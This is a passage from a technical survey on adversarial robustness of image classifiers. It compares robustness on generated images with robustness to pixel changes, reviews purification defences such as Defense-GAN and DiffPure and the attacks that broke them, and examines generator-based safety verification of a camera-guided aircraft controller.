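Zhang and colleagues showed that the known theorems about the inevitability of adversarial examples don't account for the poor pixel scores of the classifiers they tested. They also concluded that earlier claims of inevitability do not apply to real image distributions, but their evidence is narrower, since all the images in the comparison came from GANs and had at most 32 by 32 pixels.

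### Classifying the nearest generated image

The conversion by Fawzi and colleagues doesn't need true labels. Given any image x, find the generated image closest to it and return the original classifier's label for that one:

f̃(x) = f(g(z*)), where z* minimises ‖g(z) − x‖

The classifiers f̃ and f agree on the support, because the nearest generated image to a generated image is the image itself. Therefore r_in and clean accuracy on generated images stay the same. By the theorem, the pixel distance of f̃ is at least half of r_in.

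The proof takes a few lines. Start from a generated image x, and let x′ be any image that f̃ labels differently. Let y be the generated image nearest to x′. Because x is also a generated image, y can't be farther from x′ than x is. Going from x to y by way of x′ therefore covers at most twice the distance from x to x′:

‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − y‖ ≤ 2 · ‖x − x′‖

But f gives x and y different labels and both are in the support, so they are at least r_in apart. The pixel change from x to x′ must therefore be at least r_in/2 long. The argument works in any norm.

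In the toy example, the point of the support nearest to (x1, x2) in l2 is (x1, 0), so f̃ returns the sign of x1. The boundary is now vertical, and the pixel distance from (1, 0) rises from 0.10 to 1, which equals r_in, so the conversion loses nothing. In l-infinity, however, many points on the axis can be equally close to the same image, and a poor choice among them can reduce the distance to about a half.

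In l2, too, the loss can be as large as the theorem allows. Suppose an image is a single number and the support consists of two points, −1 with the label "minus" and 1 with the label "plus". The two points are 2 apart, so r_in = 2 for both. The new classifier changes its answer at the midpoint, 0, so both pixel distances are 1. Any classifier that labels both points correctly has to change its answer somewhere between them, so the two pixel distances can't add up to more than 2 and can't both be greater than 1.

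The conversion preserves the original classifier's mistakes along with its correct answers. If f mislabels a generated image that is far from f's decision boundary, f̃ will also mislabel every image close to it.

Real photographs also rarely lie in a generator's support. If a photograph is a distance s from the nearest generated image, the same argument guarantees a pixel distance of r_in/2 − s, with r_in measured at that generated image. With r_in = 2, a photograph that is 1 away from the support has no guarantee. The Wasserstein term doesn't restore it, because that term is an average and an individual photograph may lie much farther from the support.

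### Projection as a defence

Finding the nearest generated image can be very hard. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) proves that deciding whether a generator can produce a given image is NP-complete, even for networks with four layers. An approximate answer isn't necessarily easier to find. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Keles and Hegde, 2023) shows that, under a standard conjecture about computation, deciding whether any generated image lies within a given l2 distance of a target image can take time exponential in the length of the code. These are worst-case results, so trained generators may be easier to search, but a defender can't rely on that.

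*Defense-GAN* (2018) nevertheless tested this idea. The defence runs gradient descent on the code from several random starting points, then classifies the generated image it finds closest to the input. It assumes that real digits are near the GAN's support and adversarial examples are farther away, so projection should remove most of the disturbance.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) broke several defences, including *Defense-GAN*. The attackers first considered a perfect projection, which would leave unchanged any image the generator can already produce. They searched the generator's codes for an image that was close to a test digit but that the classifier mislabelled, and they succeeded every time. The average change to the digit was 1.46 times as long as the one needed to fool the unprotected network.

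The theorem guarantees half of the on-support distance, and that half is 0.73 times the pixel distance that already fooled the network. Judging by these averages, a perfect projection would have multiplied the pixel distance by between 0.73 and 1.46, so there was little on-support robustness to convert into robustness to arbitrary pixel changes.

The attack on a perfect projection failed against the real system, because the system's imperfect search moved the images to other points. The attackers then ran the projection as usual but calculated gradients as if it left the image unchanged. This reduced *Defense-GAN*'s accuracy on MNIST to 55%. The same method reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, a similar defence for CIFAR-10, to 9%, although its designers had reported 46%.

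A 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%. *Defense-GAN* had claimed 96%. The attack searched for a code whose image the classifier mislabelled even after small random shifts, so the defence no longer benefited from an imprecise projection. The attack could change a digit by up to 4.0 in l2, the same distance as turning 16 black pixels white, which is a generous allowance.

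Jalal and colleagues then used the generator for training. They searched for two codes whose images are close together but get very different outputs from the classifier, and trained the classifier to treat the two images alike. If real photographs lie within s of the support and the pixel limit is ε, the two images may be up to 2s + 2ε apart, by the same triangle argument as in the conversion theorem. If the generator is poor, s must be large, which can make the classifier overcautious.

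The triangle argument holds for a system that classifies the nearest generated image, but not for one that classifies the input directly. If we remove the codes between −0.5 and 0.5 from the toy example, any two generated points with different labels are at least 1 apart, so there would be nothing for this training to correct at smaller distances. But moving the point (1, 0) by only 0.10 can still change its prediction.

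Jalal and colleagues combined their method with ordinary adversarial training, which does cover changes off the support. The combination reached 96.26% robust accuracy under PGD on real MNIST test digits with changes of up to 1.5 in l2, compared with 91.88% for the best earlier method. This is good evidence that a generator can help with pixel robustness on simple images, but it doesn't show that projection alone is an effective defense.

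### Purification with diffusion models

The idea returned in 2022 with DiffPure, a defence that adds random noise to the input, which should drown out the attacker's change, and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% at 8/255.

That figure depended on how accurately the attack calculated gradients. According to *NADD* (2026), the denoising can take several hundred steps, and calculating the full gradient through all of them requires a lot of computation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) re-evaluated the defence with full gradients instead of the approximation DiffPure's designers had used, which lowered the estimate to 46.84%. *ADBM* (2024) reported a similar 45.83%, with a clean accuracy of 90.49%. The best adversarially trained networks now score about 75%.

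Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purifying attacked CIFAR-10 images with a standard diffusion model moved them further from the clean originals, contrary to what many people had assumed. The average l2 distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64. By the triangle argument, moving to the nearest generated image could at most have doubled the distance, to 2.15, if the clean image was in the support. Purification is therefore not the projection in the theorem, and the guarantee of half the distance doesn't apply to it.

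Most of the movement came from the random noise. When Liu and Wei used the same noise for every input, images that started close together ended up even closer, with the radius of the group shrinking from 1.00 to 0.24. They explained this with a model in which the data follow a normal distribution. One denoising step of size h multiplies a change along a direction with variance σ² by

1 − h/σ²

With h = 0.009, purification keeps 99% of the length of a change along a direction with variance 1, but only 10% along a direction with variance 0.01. It therefore shrinks changes that leave the support and largely preserves changes along it. A classifier that is fragile on the support stays fragile after purification, as it would after a perfect projection.

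The shrinking gives some protection, but less than the published scores indicated. When the attacker knew the exact noise that the defence would use, robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet at 4/255. These lower figures underestimate the robustness of a system that draws new noise each time, because an attacker can't predict the noise. But an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly doesn't need to predict it. If an altered image fools the system on one draw in five, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 89% of the time.

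*DiffBreak*, a 2025 paper, concludes that diffusion purification fails when an evaluation accounts for both its randomness and repeated submissions. Some of the paper's attacks limit how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes, so those results aren't directly comparable with scores at a per-pixel limit of 8/255.

Researchers are still trying to repair the defence of searching for the nearest generated image. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, use a softer version of this search. They adjust the input step by step, balancing closeness to the original against naturalness as measured by a diffusion model. Their method improved robust accuracy over earlier purifiers, mainly against l-infinity changes. They also warn that attacks that mishandle the gradients of such a search can make the defence look far stronger than it is.

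Keeping the choice of purifier secret may not help much. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether images altered to defeat one diffusion purifier, with changes limited to 4/255, also worked against others. They fooled the other systems 80.4% of the time on average. This average includes simple filters and JPEG compression as well as diffusion models. All the systems used the same classifier after the purifier, so an attacker who also had to guess the classifier might do worse.

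The same question now comes up for AI agents that read web pages as images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) found that JPEG compression kept an agent's accuracy at 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence, but only 8.3% when the attacker did. Adding random noise instead gave a similar drop, from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, and these are simple transformations that don't use a generator, but attacks that accounted for the defence also broke *Defense-GAN* and lowered DiffPure's score.

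## Do classifiers that pass one test pass the other?

Fawzi and colleagues described a way to convert any classifier so that its robustness to arbitrary pixel changes is at least half its robustness on realistic generated images. Developers don't apply this conversion to ordinary networks, so a network's two scores may be only weakly related.

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) described a CIFAR-10 classifier that is accurate on the data but very inaccurate just outside it. They started from an ordinary network that labelled 92.0% of the test images correctly, and 87.3% after they added a random whole number between −8 and 8 to every pixel value. They also trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and so gives a probability p(x) to any image x. They scored images in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / 3,072, so less probable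 images score higher. The test images average 3.0.

The new classifier returns the network's label for any image that scores below 4.5 and a random label for any other. Only 175 of the 10,000 test images score 4.5 or more, but 9,874 of the noisy copies do. A random label is right 10% of the time, so the accuracies should be roughly

unaltered images: 0.9825 × 92.0% + 0.0175 × 10% = 90.6%

noisy images: 0.0126 × 87.3% + 0.9874 × 10% = 11.0%

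The two classifiers agree on every image that scores below 4.5, so they get the same result on any on-support test that uses only such images. Nobody would deploy a classifier with this rule. The example proves only that good behaviour on the data doesn't guarantee pixel robustness, even against random noise.

The original network lost fewer than five points of accuracy on the noisy images, even though nearly all of them were improbable according to the PixelCNN. Leaving the data distribution therefore doesn't cause errors by itself. Song, Nowozin and colleagues attribute this tolerance to inductive bias, the tendency of a network to favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. But a gradient attack, which deliberately searches for changes that cause errors, reduced the network's accuracy to 0% with the same limit of 8 levels.

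### Distances measured on generated images

Fawzi and colleagues measured both distances for six trained networks. They generated images with one GAN for house numbers (SVHN) and another for CIFAR-10, then searched for the smallest change to each image that altered a network's prediction. The table gives the distance within which the predicted label changes for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of the typical image norm.

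| Data and network | Error rate | On-support distance | Pixel distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 11% | 0.033 | 0.0039 | 8.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.031 | 0.011 | 2.8 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.031 | 0.014 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5.5% | 0.0048 | 0.00023 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0059 | 0.00020 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.0083 | 0.0020 | 4.2 |

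On SVHN, the pixel distance of ResNet-101 is 3.6 times that of LeNet, a much smaller and older design, but their on-support distances are almost the same. Judged only by on-support distance, LeNet would rank slightly ahead, even though it makes more than twice as many errors and far smaller pixel changes alter its predictions.

Fawzi and colleagues noted that the ratio between the distances approaches 2 as the networks become more complex, which matches the factor in their theorem. This may be a coincidence, because the theorem describes a classifier that looks up the nearest generated image, which none of these networks does, and because on CIFAR-10 the ratio is larger for the Wide ResNet than for the less accurate VGG.

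Adversarial training against arbitrary pixel changes increased the Wide ResNet's pixel distance tenfold, but its on-support distance by only about 40%. It also raised the error rate from 3.9% to 16.0%. The larger distances don't make up for those errors, because neither distance uses the true label. For example, a classifier that gave every image the same label would have an infinite distance on both measures.

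None of the six networks did well on the support in absolute terms. For the ordinary Wide ResNet, a quarter of the generated images changed label when the code moved by about 0.03, while two codes drawn at random are typically about 14 apart. Even with adversarial training, the on-support distance was only about a twelfth of the theoretical limit for this generator. These distances come from an imperfect search, so the true ones may be smaller.

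### The effect of more training data

The networks in that comparison differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affected each distance. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, kept the architecture fixed and varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. They trained five networks at each size and averaged the results. Networks trained on more images generalise better, meaning they make fewer errors on new images, so the design shows which kind of robustness improves with generalisation.

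Stutz and colleagues also counted only real errors. Let p(y | x) be the true probability that image x has label y. An altered image x̃, made from an image with label y, is an on-manifold adversarial example if

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

The original label must still be the most likely one.

Applying the definition requires knowing the true labels, so Stutz and colleagues made a dataset whose true labels are known. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. A known program draws every image with the letter as one of its settings, so a search can vary the distortion without changing the label. For handwritten characters (EMNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA), they trained a separate generator for each class and assumed that each produced only images of its own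 class.

The latent search could change each entry of the code by up to 0.3, and the pixel attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. These limits are in different units, so the two success rates can't be compared directly. We can still compare how each rate changed as the networks became more accurate. Both rates count only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

As test error fell, the latent search succeeded less often. The relationship was clear for the typefaces and EMNIST, and weaker for Fashion-MNIST, where the generator's images were less like the network's real errors. The success rate of the pixel attack hardly changed with test error, except for networks with adversarial training, which became more robust to pixel changes as they became more accurate.

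A limit of 0.3 is so large that attacks fool most undefended networks on nearly every image, which alone could hide a relationship between robustness and accuracy. But on CelebA, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the change needed to fool each network, and that didn't depend on test error either.

They found a likely reason by locating the undistorted data point nearest to each successful pixel attack. For the typefaces, the nearest image that the drawing program could produce was almost always the original test image, which means the attacks had moved away from the set of possible letters at nearly a right angle. More pictures of letters give a network no information about directions in which letters never vary, just as more points on the axis could not correct the toy classifier's tilt.

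Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-support robustness is essentially generalisation. The formula by Zhang and colleagues partly supports this, because a lower error rate on generated images also lowers the minimum share of images that lie close to an error. The actual share can be higher, depending on where the errors are. If one classifier's errors are clustered in one corner of the code space and another's are scattered everywhere, a search of nearby codes will find far more failures in the second, even if both have the same error rate. Clean accuracy is therefore a useful guide to the result of a latent search but can't replace the search.

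Stutz and colleagues found that more training data made their networks more accurate without making them less robust to pixel changes, so they disagree with researchers who had argued that accuracy and pixel robustness necessarily conflict. They point out that in one theoretical argument for the conflict, the attacker can change the true label. Adversarial training gave lower accuracy than ordinary training on the same number of images, but matched it with 1.5 to 2 times as many typeface images.

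Training on the misclassified images found by latent search made the networks noticeably more accurate on the typefaces, especially with few training images, but hardly helped on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator was poorer. Mixing these images into ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy but lowered pixel robustness. A developer with a fixed amount of data may therefore have to choose between the two scores, even if a classifier could in principle do well on both.

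### Five training methods on three datasets

Buzhinsky and colleagues compared training methods instead of amounts of data. For each of three datasets, they trained five small networks. They trained the first for a single pass through the data, so that it would be less accurate, and the second for several passes. They trained the third with the usual random variations of the training images, the fourth with visible random noise added to the images, and the fifth with both. They chose noise because it makes networks more robust to pixel attacks with less computation than adversarial training.

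Their latent measures are counterparts of familiar pixel measures. The simplest is accuracy on generated images. Another adds random noise to the code l of a real image:

l′ = (l + ε·δ) / √(1 + ε²)

δ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. The division keeps the new codes as spread out as the old ones, so the noise does not make the images less typical on average. Random noise rarely caused errors, so Buzhinsky and colleagues also ran a worst-case search. They divided the code by the same factor, which shrinks it by about 11% for ε = 0.5, then used gradients to look for the smallest further change that made the classifier wrong.

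The table shows the results for CelebA, where the networks labelled faces as male or female, and for LSUN, where they distinguished bedrooms from the outsides of churches. "Pixel" is the average size of the smallest pixel change that caused an error, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value. "Latent" is the same measure for changes to the code, taken per code entry. On this scale a typical code has size 1.

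| Training | CelebA accuracy | CelebA pixel | CelebA latent | LSUN accuracy | LSUN pixel | LSUN latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.080 | 94.3% | 0.0025 | 0.079 |
| Several passes | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.097 | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.106 |
| Usual variations | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.091 | 97.5% | 0.0051 | 0.104 |
| Noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.096 | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.098 |
| Variations and noise | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.083 | 95.0% | 0.0192 | 0.102 |

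On both datasets, ranking the networks by clean accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by latent distance, except that the last two places are swapped. Ranking them by pixel distance gives a very different order. Compared with the network that had several ordinary passes, training with noise multiplied the pixel distance by 3.5 on CelebA and 5.4 on LSUN but slightly reduced the latent distance on both.

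Some of the link between accuracy and latent distance is built in, because an image that the classifier already gets wrong needs no change to be misclassified. This can explain little of the link, since a three-point gap in accuracy would change the average latent distance by only about 3%, whereas the best CelebA network's latent distance is 21% larger than the worst one's.

Buzhinsky and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy measures a classifier's errors on random natural images, while latent distance measures how near the worst natural images are. They call this explanation speculative, but it fits the results from Stutz and colleagues, who used different data and varied accuracy in a different way.

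In the latent search, fooling the noise-trained networks took no larger a change in the code, but the altered images that fooled them were further from the originals in pixels. The pattern is similar in Fawzi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, where adversarial training increased the on-support distance by 40% in pixels but only 20% in the code. Whether pixel training helps on the support therefore depends partly on whether the tester measures the change in the image or in the code.

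On MNIST, by contrast, networks with larger pixel distances also tended to have larger latent distances. Their clean accuracy ranged only from 98.2% to 99.2%, so accuracy can explain little of this pattern. The MNIST searches strayed outside the generator's training range, so the pattern may reflect the generator more than the digits. It is still evidence against a general rule that pixel and latent robustness are unrelated.

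Five networks per dataset are too few to establish such a rule. Each had about 300,000 parameters, and two of the three tasks had only two classes. LSUN's validation set contained 600 images, so an accuracy of 95% is uncertain by almost two percentage points, which is enough to reorder the bottom three networks. Buzhinsky and colleagues also warn that their search may have missed smaller changes. If so, the reported latent distances are too large, and the networks could be in the wrong order.

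### Large classifiers and real photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) studied much larger networks and used real photographs instead of a generator. It tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that co-author Benjamin Recht and other colleagues had collected earlier to reproduce the original test set.

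More accurate networks usually do better on new photographs too, so Taori and colleagues subtracted the effect of accuracy. They defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the new photographs, and β gives the acc₂ that an ordinary network with the same acc₁ would have. Suppose that ordinary networks with 75% accuracy on the original set typically score 63% on the new one. A network that scores 75% and 65% then has an effective robustness of 2 points.

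They calculated a similar figure for PGD attacks and compared the two across networks with special training or extra data. The correlation was −0.05, so a network's resistance to pixel attacks was almost no guide to how well it would cope with ImageNetV2. Resistance to artificial corruptions such as blur and fog was only a slightly better guide, with a correlation of 0.24. Only training on much more data helped on several sets of new photographs, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

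Adversarial training did help with some other natural changes. In one test, classifiers labelled a video frame and its near-identical neighbours, and were scored on the frame they did worst on. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But they started from lower accuracy, and the adversarially trained versions of one common network, ResNet-50, were less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary version, by 8.5 and 0.7 points.

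The clearest benefit was on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Pixel robustness can therefore carry over to realistic images, despite Taori and colleagues' correlation for ImageNetV2. Whether it does depends on how the images differ from the training photographs.

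These tests are indirect evidence about on-support robustness in today's classifiers. All 204 networks date from 2020 or earlier, and except for the videos, the tests measured average accuracy and did not search for the worst realistic image.

The more recent *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on generated images in which conditions such as snow or drawing style change by gradually increasing amounts. One of the classifiers was itself a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image, tries to remove it once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the most accurate result. Its accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 points on snow and cartoon images, compared with 7 points for a vision transformer with ordinary supervised training and 5 for one that had first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The differences grew as the changes became more severe.

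In their review of earlier work, Huang and colleagues list resistance to adversarial pixel changes as a strength of diffusion classifiers. If that holds for the model in *CNS-Bench*, it would rank well on adversarial pixel changes but poorly on realistic generated images. However, the evidence on the two tests comes from separate studies, and the *CNS-Bench* comparison covered only two kinds of change. It used about 12,000 generated images to limit the computation required.

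*CNS-Bench* also found that classifiers were more robust to the generated changes after pretraining on a larger set of labelled photographs, and even more robust after pretraining without labels. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding that broader data helps on real photographs. Neither result depends on training against pixel attacks.

### How much of image space a class takes up

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli offered a geometric explanation for poor pixel robustness. For each class, they studied the region of image space where the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. An on-support test covers only the part of this region that contains realistic images. The rest could be enormous without affecting the on-support score or clean accuracy.

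To sample the region, they started from random static and used gradients to raise the probability of the class until it passed 0.9. They then measured how many directions the resulting images varied in, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

Here λ_j is the variance of the images along direction j. If the images vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20.

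Real CIFAR-10 images of a single class have a ratio of about 10. For the ordinarily trained network on the RobustBench list, the ratio was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust network. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, where real images of one class have a ratio of about 20 and the ratio for an ordinary network's regions exceeded 130,000. Most of the sampled images looked like static, but those for a few classes in the most robust networks showed a recognisable horse, dog or deer.

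A simplified model shows how the region's number of dimensions could affect robustness. Suppose that the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a space of D dimensions. The squared difference between two random pixel values between 0 and 1 is 1/6 on average. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so choosing the point in it nearest to a random image can't reduce the difference in those directions. The image's squared distance from the region is therefore at least (D − d)/6 on average. For CIFAR-10, this minimum is 510 if d is 10, but only 2 if d is 3,060. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of 3, so an attacker allowed that change could cover the minimum distance if d is 3,060, but would fall far short if d is 10.

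The robust networks don't fit the model, though. With d at 250, the minimum would be 470, far out of an attacker's reach, yet attacks still make the best of these networks misclassify many images. A real attack starts from a photograph instead of static, and it only has to change the label, not reach a probability of 0.9.

The sampling method also makes the high ratios less surprising. If the search has to move only a short distance from each piece of static, the final images vary in nearly as many directions as the static did. By the same formula, a million images of pure static would have a ratio of about 3,063. For an ordinary network, the ratio largely reflects the fact that a small change to static can make the network confidently classify it as a cat. That is a serious failure, but the ratio is not independent evidence for its cause.

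The 0.9 threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% probability to the right class on test images they label correctly, while ordinary networks often assign 95% or more. The region above 0.9 therefore leaves out many images that a robust network gets right, so part of the fall in the ratio may reflect lower confidence.

Salvatore and colleagues go beyond the correlation and argue that networks can't become robust until their regions have about as few dimensions as real images do. A simple task shows that this isn't true of every classifier. Suppose the label depends on whether one particular pixel is black or white, and the classifier checks whether that pixel's value is above one half. The classifier withstands changes of almost half the full range to every pixel, yet its region for "white" is half of the image space and has a ratio of about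 3,071. Low-dimensional regions may still help with natural images, but none of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have them, so the correlation can't show whether reducing the dimensions would itself make a network more robust.

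## Does the generator produce the images the system will meet?

An on-support score applies only to the images its generator can produce, so its relevance to a real system depends on coverage, the share of the images the system will see that the generator can produce. The same generator can miss some of those images and also produce images the system will never receive, in which case the test counts failures that wouldn't occur in use.

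### Supports that are too small

GANs are prone to mode collapse, which means they produce only a few kinds of image. Their training rewards images that fool a second network trained to spot generated ones, and a few kinds may do that well enough. Any generator can also fail to produce images of events that are missing from its training data.

Suppose an event appears in one image per million, and a developer trains a generator on a million images drawn independently. Each image lacks the event with probability 0.999999, so the chance that they all lack it is

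(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

If 100 different events each appear in one image in a million, about 37 of them will be missing from a dataset of a million images. Reducing the chance of missing any one event to 1% takes 4.6 million images. A camera that records ten images a second takes a million in 28 hours, so a deployed system would receive an image of each event about once a day on average.

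The event is more likely to be missing from video, because successive frames aren't independent. If it lasts five seconds at ten frames per second, it fills 50 consecutive frames, so a rate of one frame per million means one occurrence per 50 million frames. A million frames of continuous video have about a 98% chance of containing none of it.

An event in the training data may still be missing from the generator's support, because a generator learns little from a handful of examples. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) describes a diffusion model trained on a deliberately unbalanced set of small photographs. The model produced unrelated images for two of the rare classes, "pretzel" and "orange". A modified training method recovered both classes.

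Other researchers have proposed adding heavy-tailed noise, which takes extreme values more often than Gaussian noise, to help diffusion models learn rare cases. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) tested this on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class had ten times as many images as its smallest. The two heavy-tailed models recovered the rare classes less well than an ordinary diffusion model.

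### Supports that are too large

A support includes the image of every possible code, and very unlikely codes often give unrealistic images. Pixel noise causes a more extreme version of this problem. Take a generator h for CIFAR-10 images and add independent normal noise to each of the 3,072 pixel values:

g(z, n) = h(z) + σ·n

The generator can produce any image x, even pure static, by setting n = (x − h(z))/σ. Its support is therefore the whole image space, so r_in equals r_unc and the on-support test is the same as the pixel test. Such a generator is plausible, because real cameras also add noise.

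To keep the on-support test distinct, the tester has to limit how improbable an image may be, or how far its code may lie from a typical one. But a limit on probability density can admit images that will never occur in practice. With σ at one level out of 255, a typical noise pattern has an l2 length of 0.22. If we pad the toy classifier to 3,072 coordinates, its boundary still lies 0.10 from the point (1, 0). A noise pattern that points straight at the boundary and just reaches it is less than half as long as a typical one, so its density is higher than typical and it falls within the limit. Yet random noise would have to move about 25 standard deviations in that one direction to cross the boundary. To exclude such images, the tester has to ask how often the failure would occur, which means the test is no longer a worst-case test.

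A small change in the limit on a code's length can also greatly change how many codes are kept. Nearly all codes of 100 standard normal numbers have lengths close to 10, so a maximum of 11 keeps about 92% of them, while a maximum of 9 keeps only about 8%. Neither limit follows from the mathematics, so whoever runs the test has to choose.

Diffusion models may be less prone to producing images far from the data. In *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?*, Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, very small errors in such a model's learned denoising steps change its output only where real data can occur. In a two-dimensional example, even large errors moved the generated points mostly along the data's support. This result is more reassuring about realism than about coverage, because the model could still produce some kinds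 of image much too rarely.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a generator as part of a safety proof. The system steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second, using a camera on the wing. Its network estimates a position instead of choosing a label, but the proof depends in the same way on whether the generator can produce the images the camera will capture.

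The aircraft's state consists of two numbers, its distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. Katz and colleagues took 10,000 images from a flight simulator, with p between −11 and 11 metres and θ between −30 and 30 degrees. They reduced each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels, the format the controller uses. The controller's network estimates p and θ from the image and sets the steering angle to

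φ = −0.74·p − 0.44·θ

which turns the aircraft back towards the centre.

The generator takes the state and two latent variables, which represent whatever else varies, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Katz and colleagues first trained a GAN, then trained a smaller network to copy it, because verification software couldn't handle the original. They also trained a small network directly as a GAN, but didn't use it because it suffered mode collapse and seemed to produce only images of the gaps between the dashes.

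Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network that takes four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues divided the possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, they used verification software to find the smallest and largest steering angles the network could output for any state in the cell and any permitted latent values. They then used the equations of motion to calculate a range of next states, and counted every cell touching that range as reachable.

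For example, an aircraft heading 4.0 to 4.5 degrees off course moves 35 to 39 centimetres sideways in a second if it doesn't turn. Depending on where in its cell it started, it could then be in any of two or three cells across the runway. Counting all of them keeps the proof sound, but it also includes positions the aircraft can't reach, and these build up from step to step. A cell may therefore be safe even if the method can't prove it.

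The first property was that the aircraft never leaves the runway, which extends 10 metres on either side of the centreline. The proof succeeded from every position on the runway if the heading error was reasonably small. It was inconclusive when the aircraft started near an edge and pointed outwards, probably because it has no time to turn. The second property was that the aircraft moves towards the centre. From any position on the runway and any heading error under 10 degrees, the reachable states shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centreline and stayed there.

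Katz and colleagues trained the generator on latent codes with values between −1 and 1, but their initial verification results showed that values near the edge often gave images with visible defects. They therefore cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8, which leaves 64% of the original square of codes. Removing defective images is reasonable, but a limit chosen after a first attempt at the proof could also remove realistic images that are difficult.

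### Recall on the training images

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so Katz and colleagues measured how well it reproduced the training data. For a training image o_i taken in state s_i, they computed the distance to the nearest generated image:

d_i = min over z of ‖G(z, s_i) − o_i‖₂

Recall is the share of training images for which d_i is at most some chosen r. The verification software also solves the minimisation that defines d_i, so the distances don't depend on whether a search happens to find the minimum. The copied generator had clearly smaller distances than the one with mode collapse, whose worst image was missing large parts of a centreline dash.

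Recall is a good way to compare two generators, but high recall doesn't extend the proof to the training images. If d_i is above zero, the generator can't produce image i exactly, so the proof doesn't apply to it. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning one pixel from white to black, or changing all 128 pixels by about 9% of their range. Earlier experiments showed that much smaller pixel changes can fool a network. Katz and colleagues suggested that future work add noise to the generated images.

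Recall on training images also can't reveal conditions that the training images lack. All 10,000 came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. A generator trained without snowy images can still have perfect recall, because none of the images used to measure recall show snow. Fresh test images would help only if they included the missing condition. If a condition appears in one image per million, 10,000 fresh images would have about a 1% chance of including it, and missing that one image would lower recall by 0.01 percentage points.

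Random noise is another condition that this generator wasn't built to produce. *SAVER* (2024) describes a test of the same taxiing task with random noise in every pixel. The aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees. The controller had to bring it within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres of taxiing, with 90% likelihood, and it failed to meet that requirement. The requirement is stricter than the properties Katz and colleagues proved, so the results don't conflict, but nobody could have predicted this failure from their proof.

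### Larger proofs

Most later work has tried to verify bigger systems with fewer inconclusive cells. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) analyses the generator, controller and equations of motion together over two control steps, so that less surplus builds up. On the taxiing task, the final set of reachable states shrank from 661 cells to 240. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) extends the analysis from the original controller, which updates its steering once a second, to continuous steering. It uses the same kind of generator, so its proof has the same gaps in coverage.

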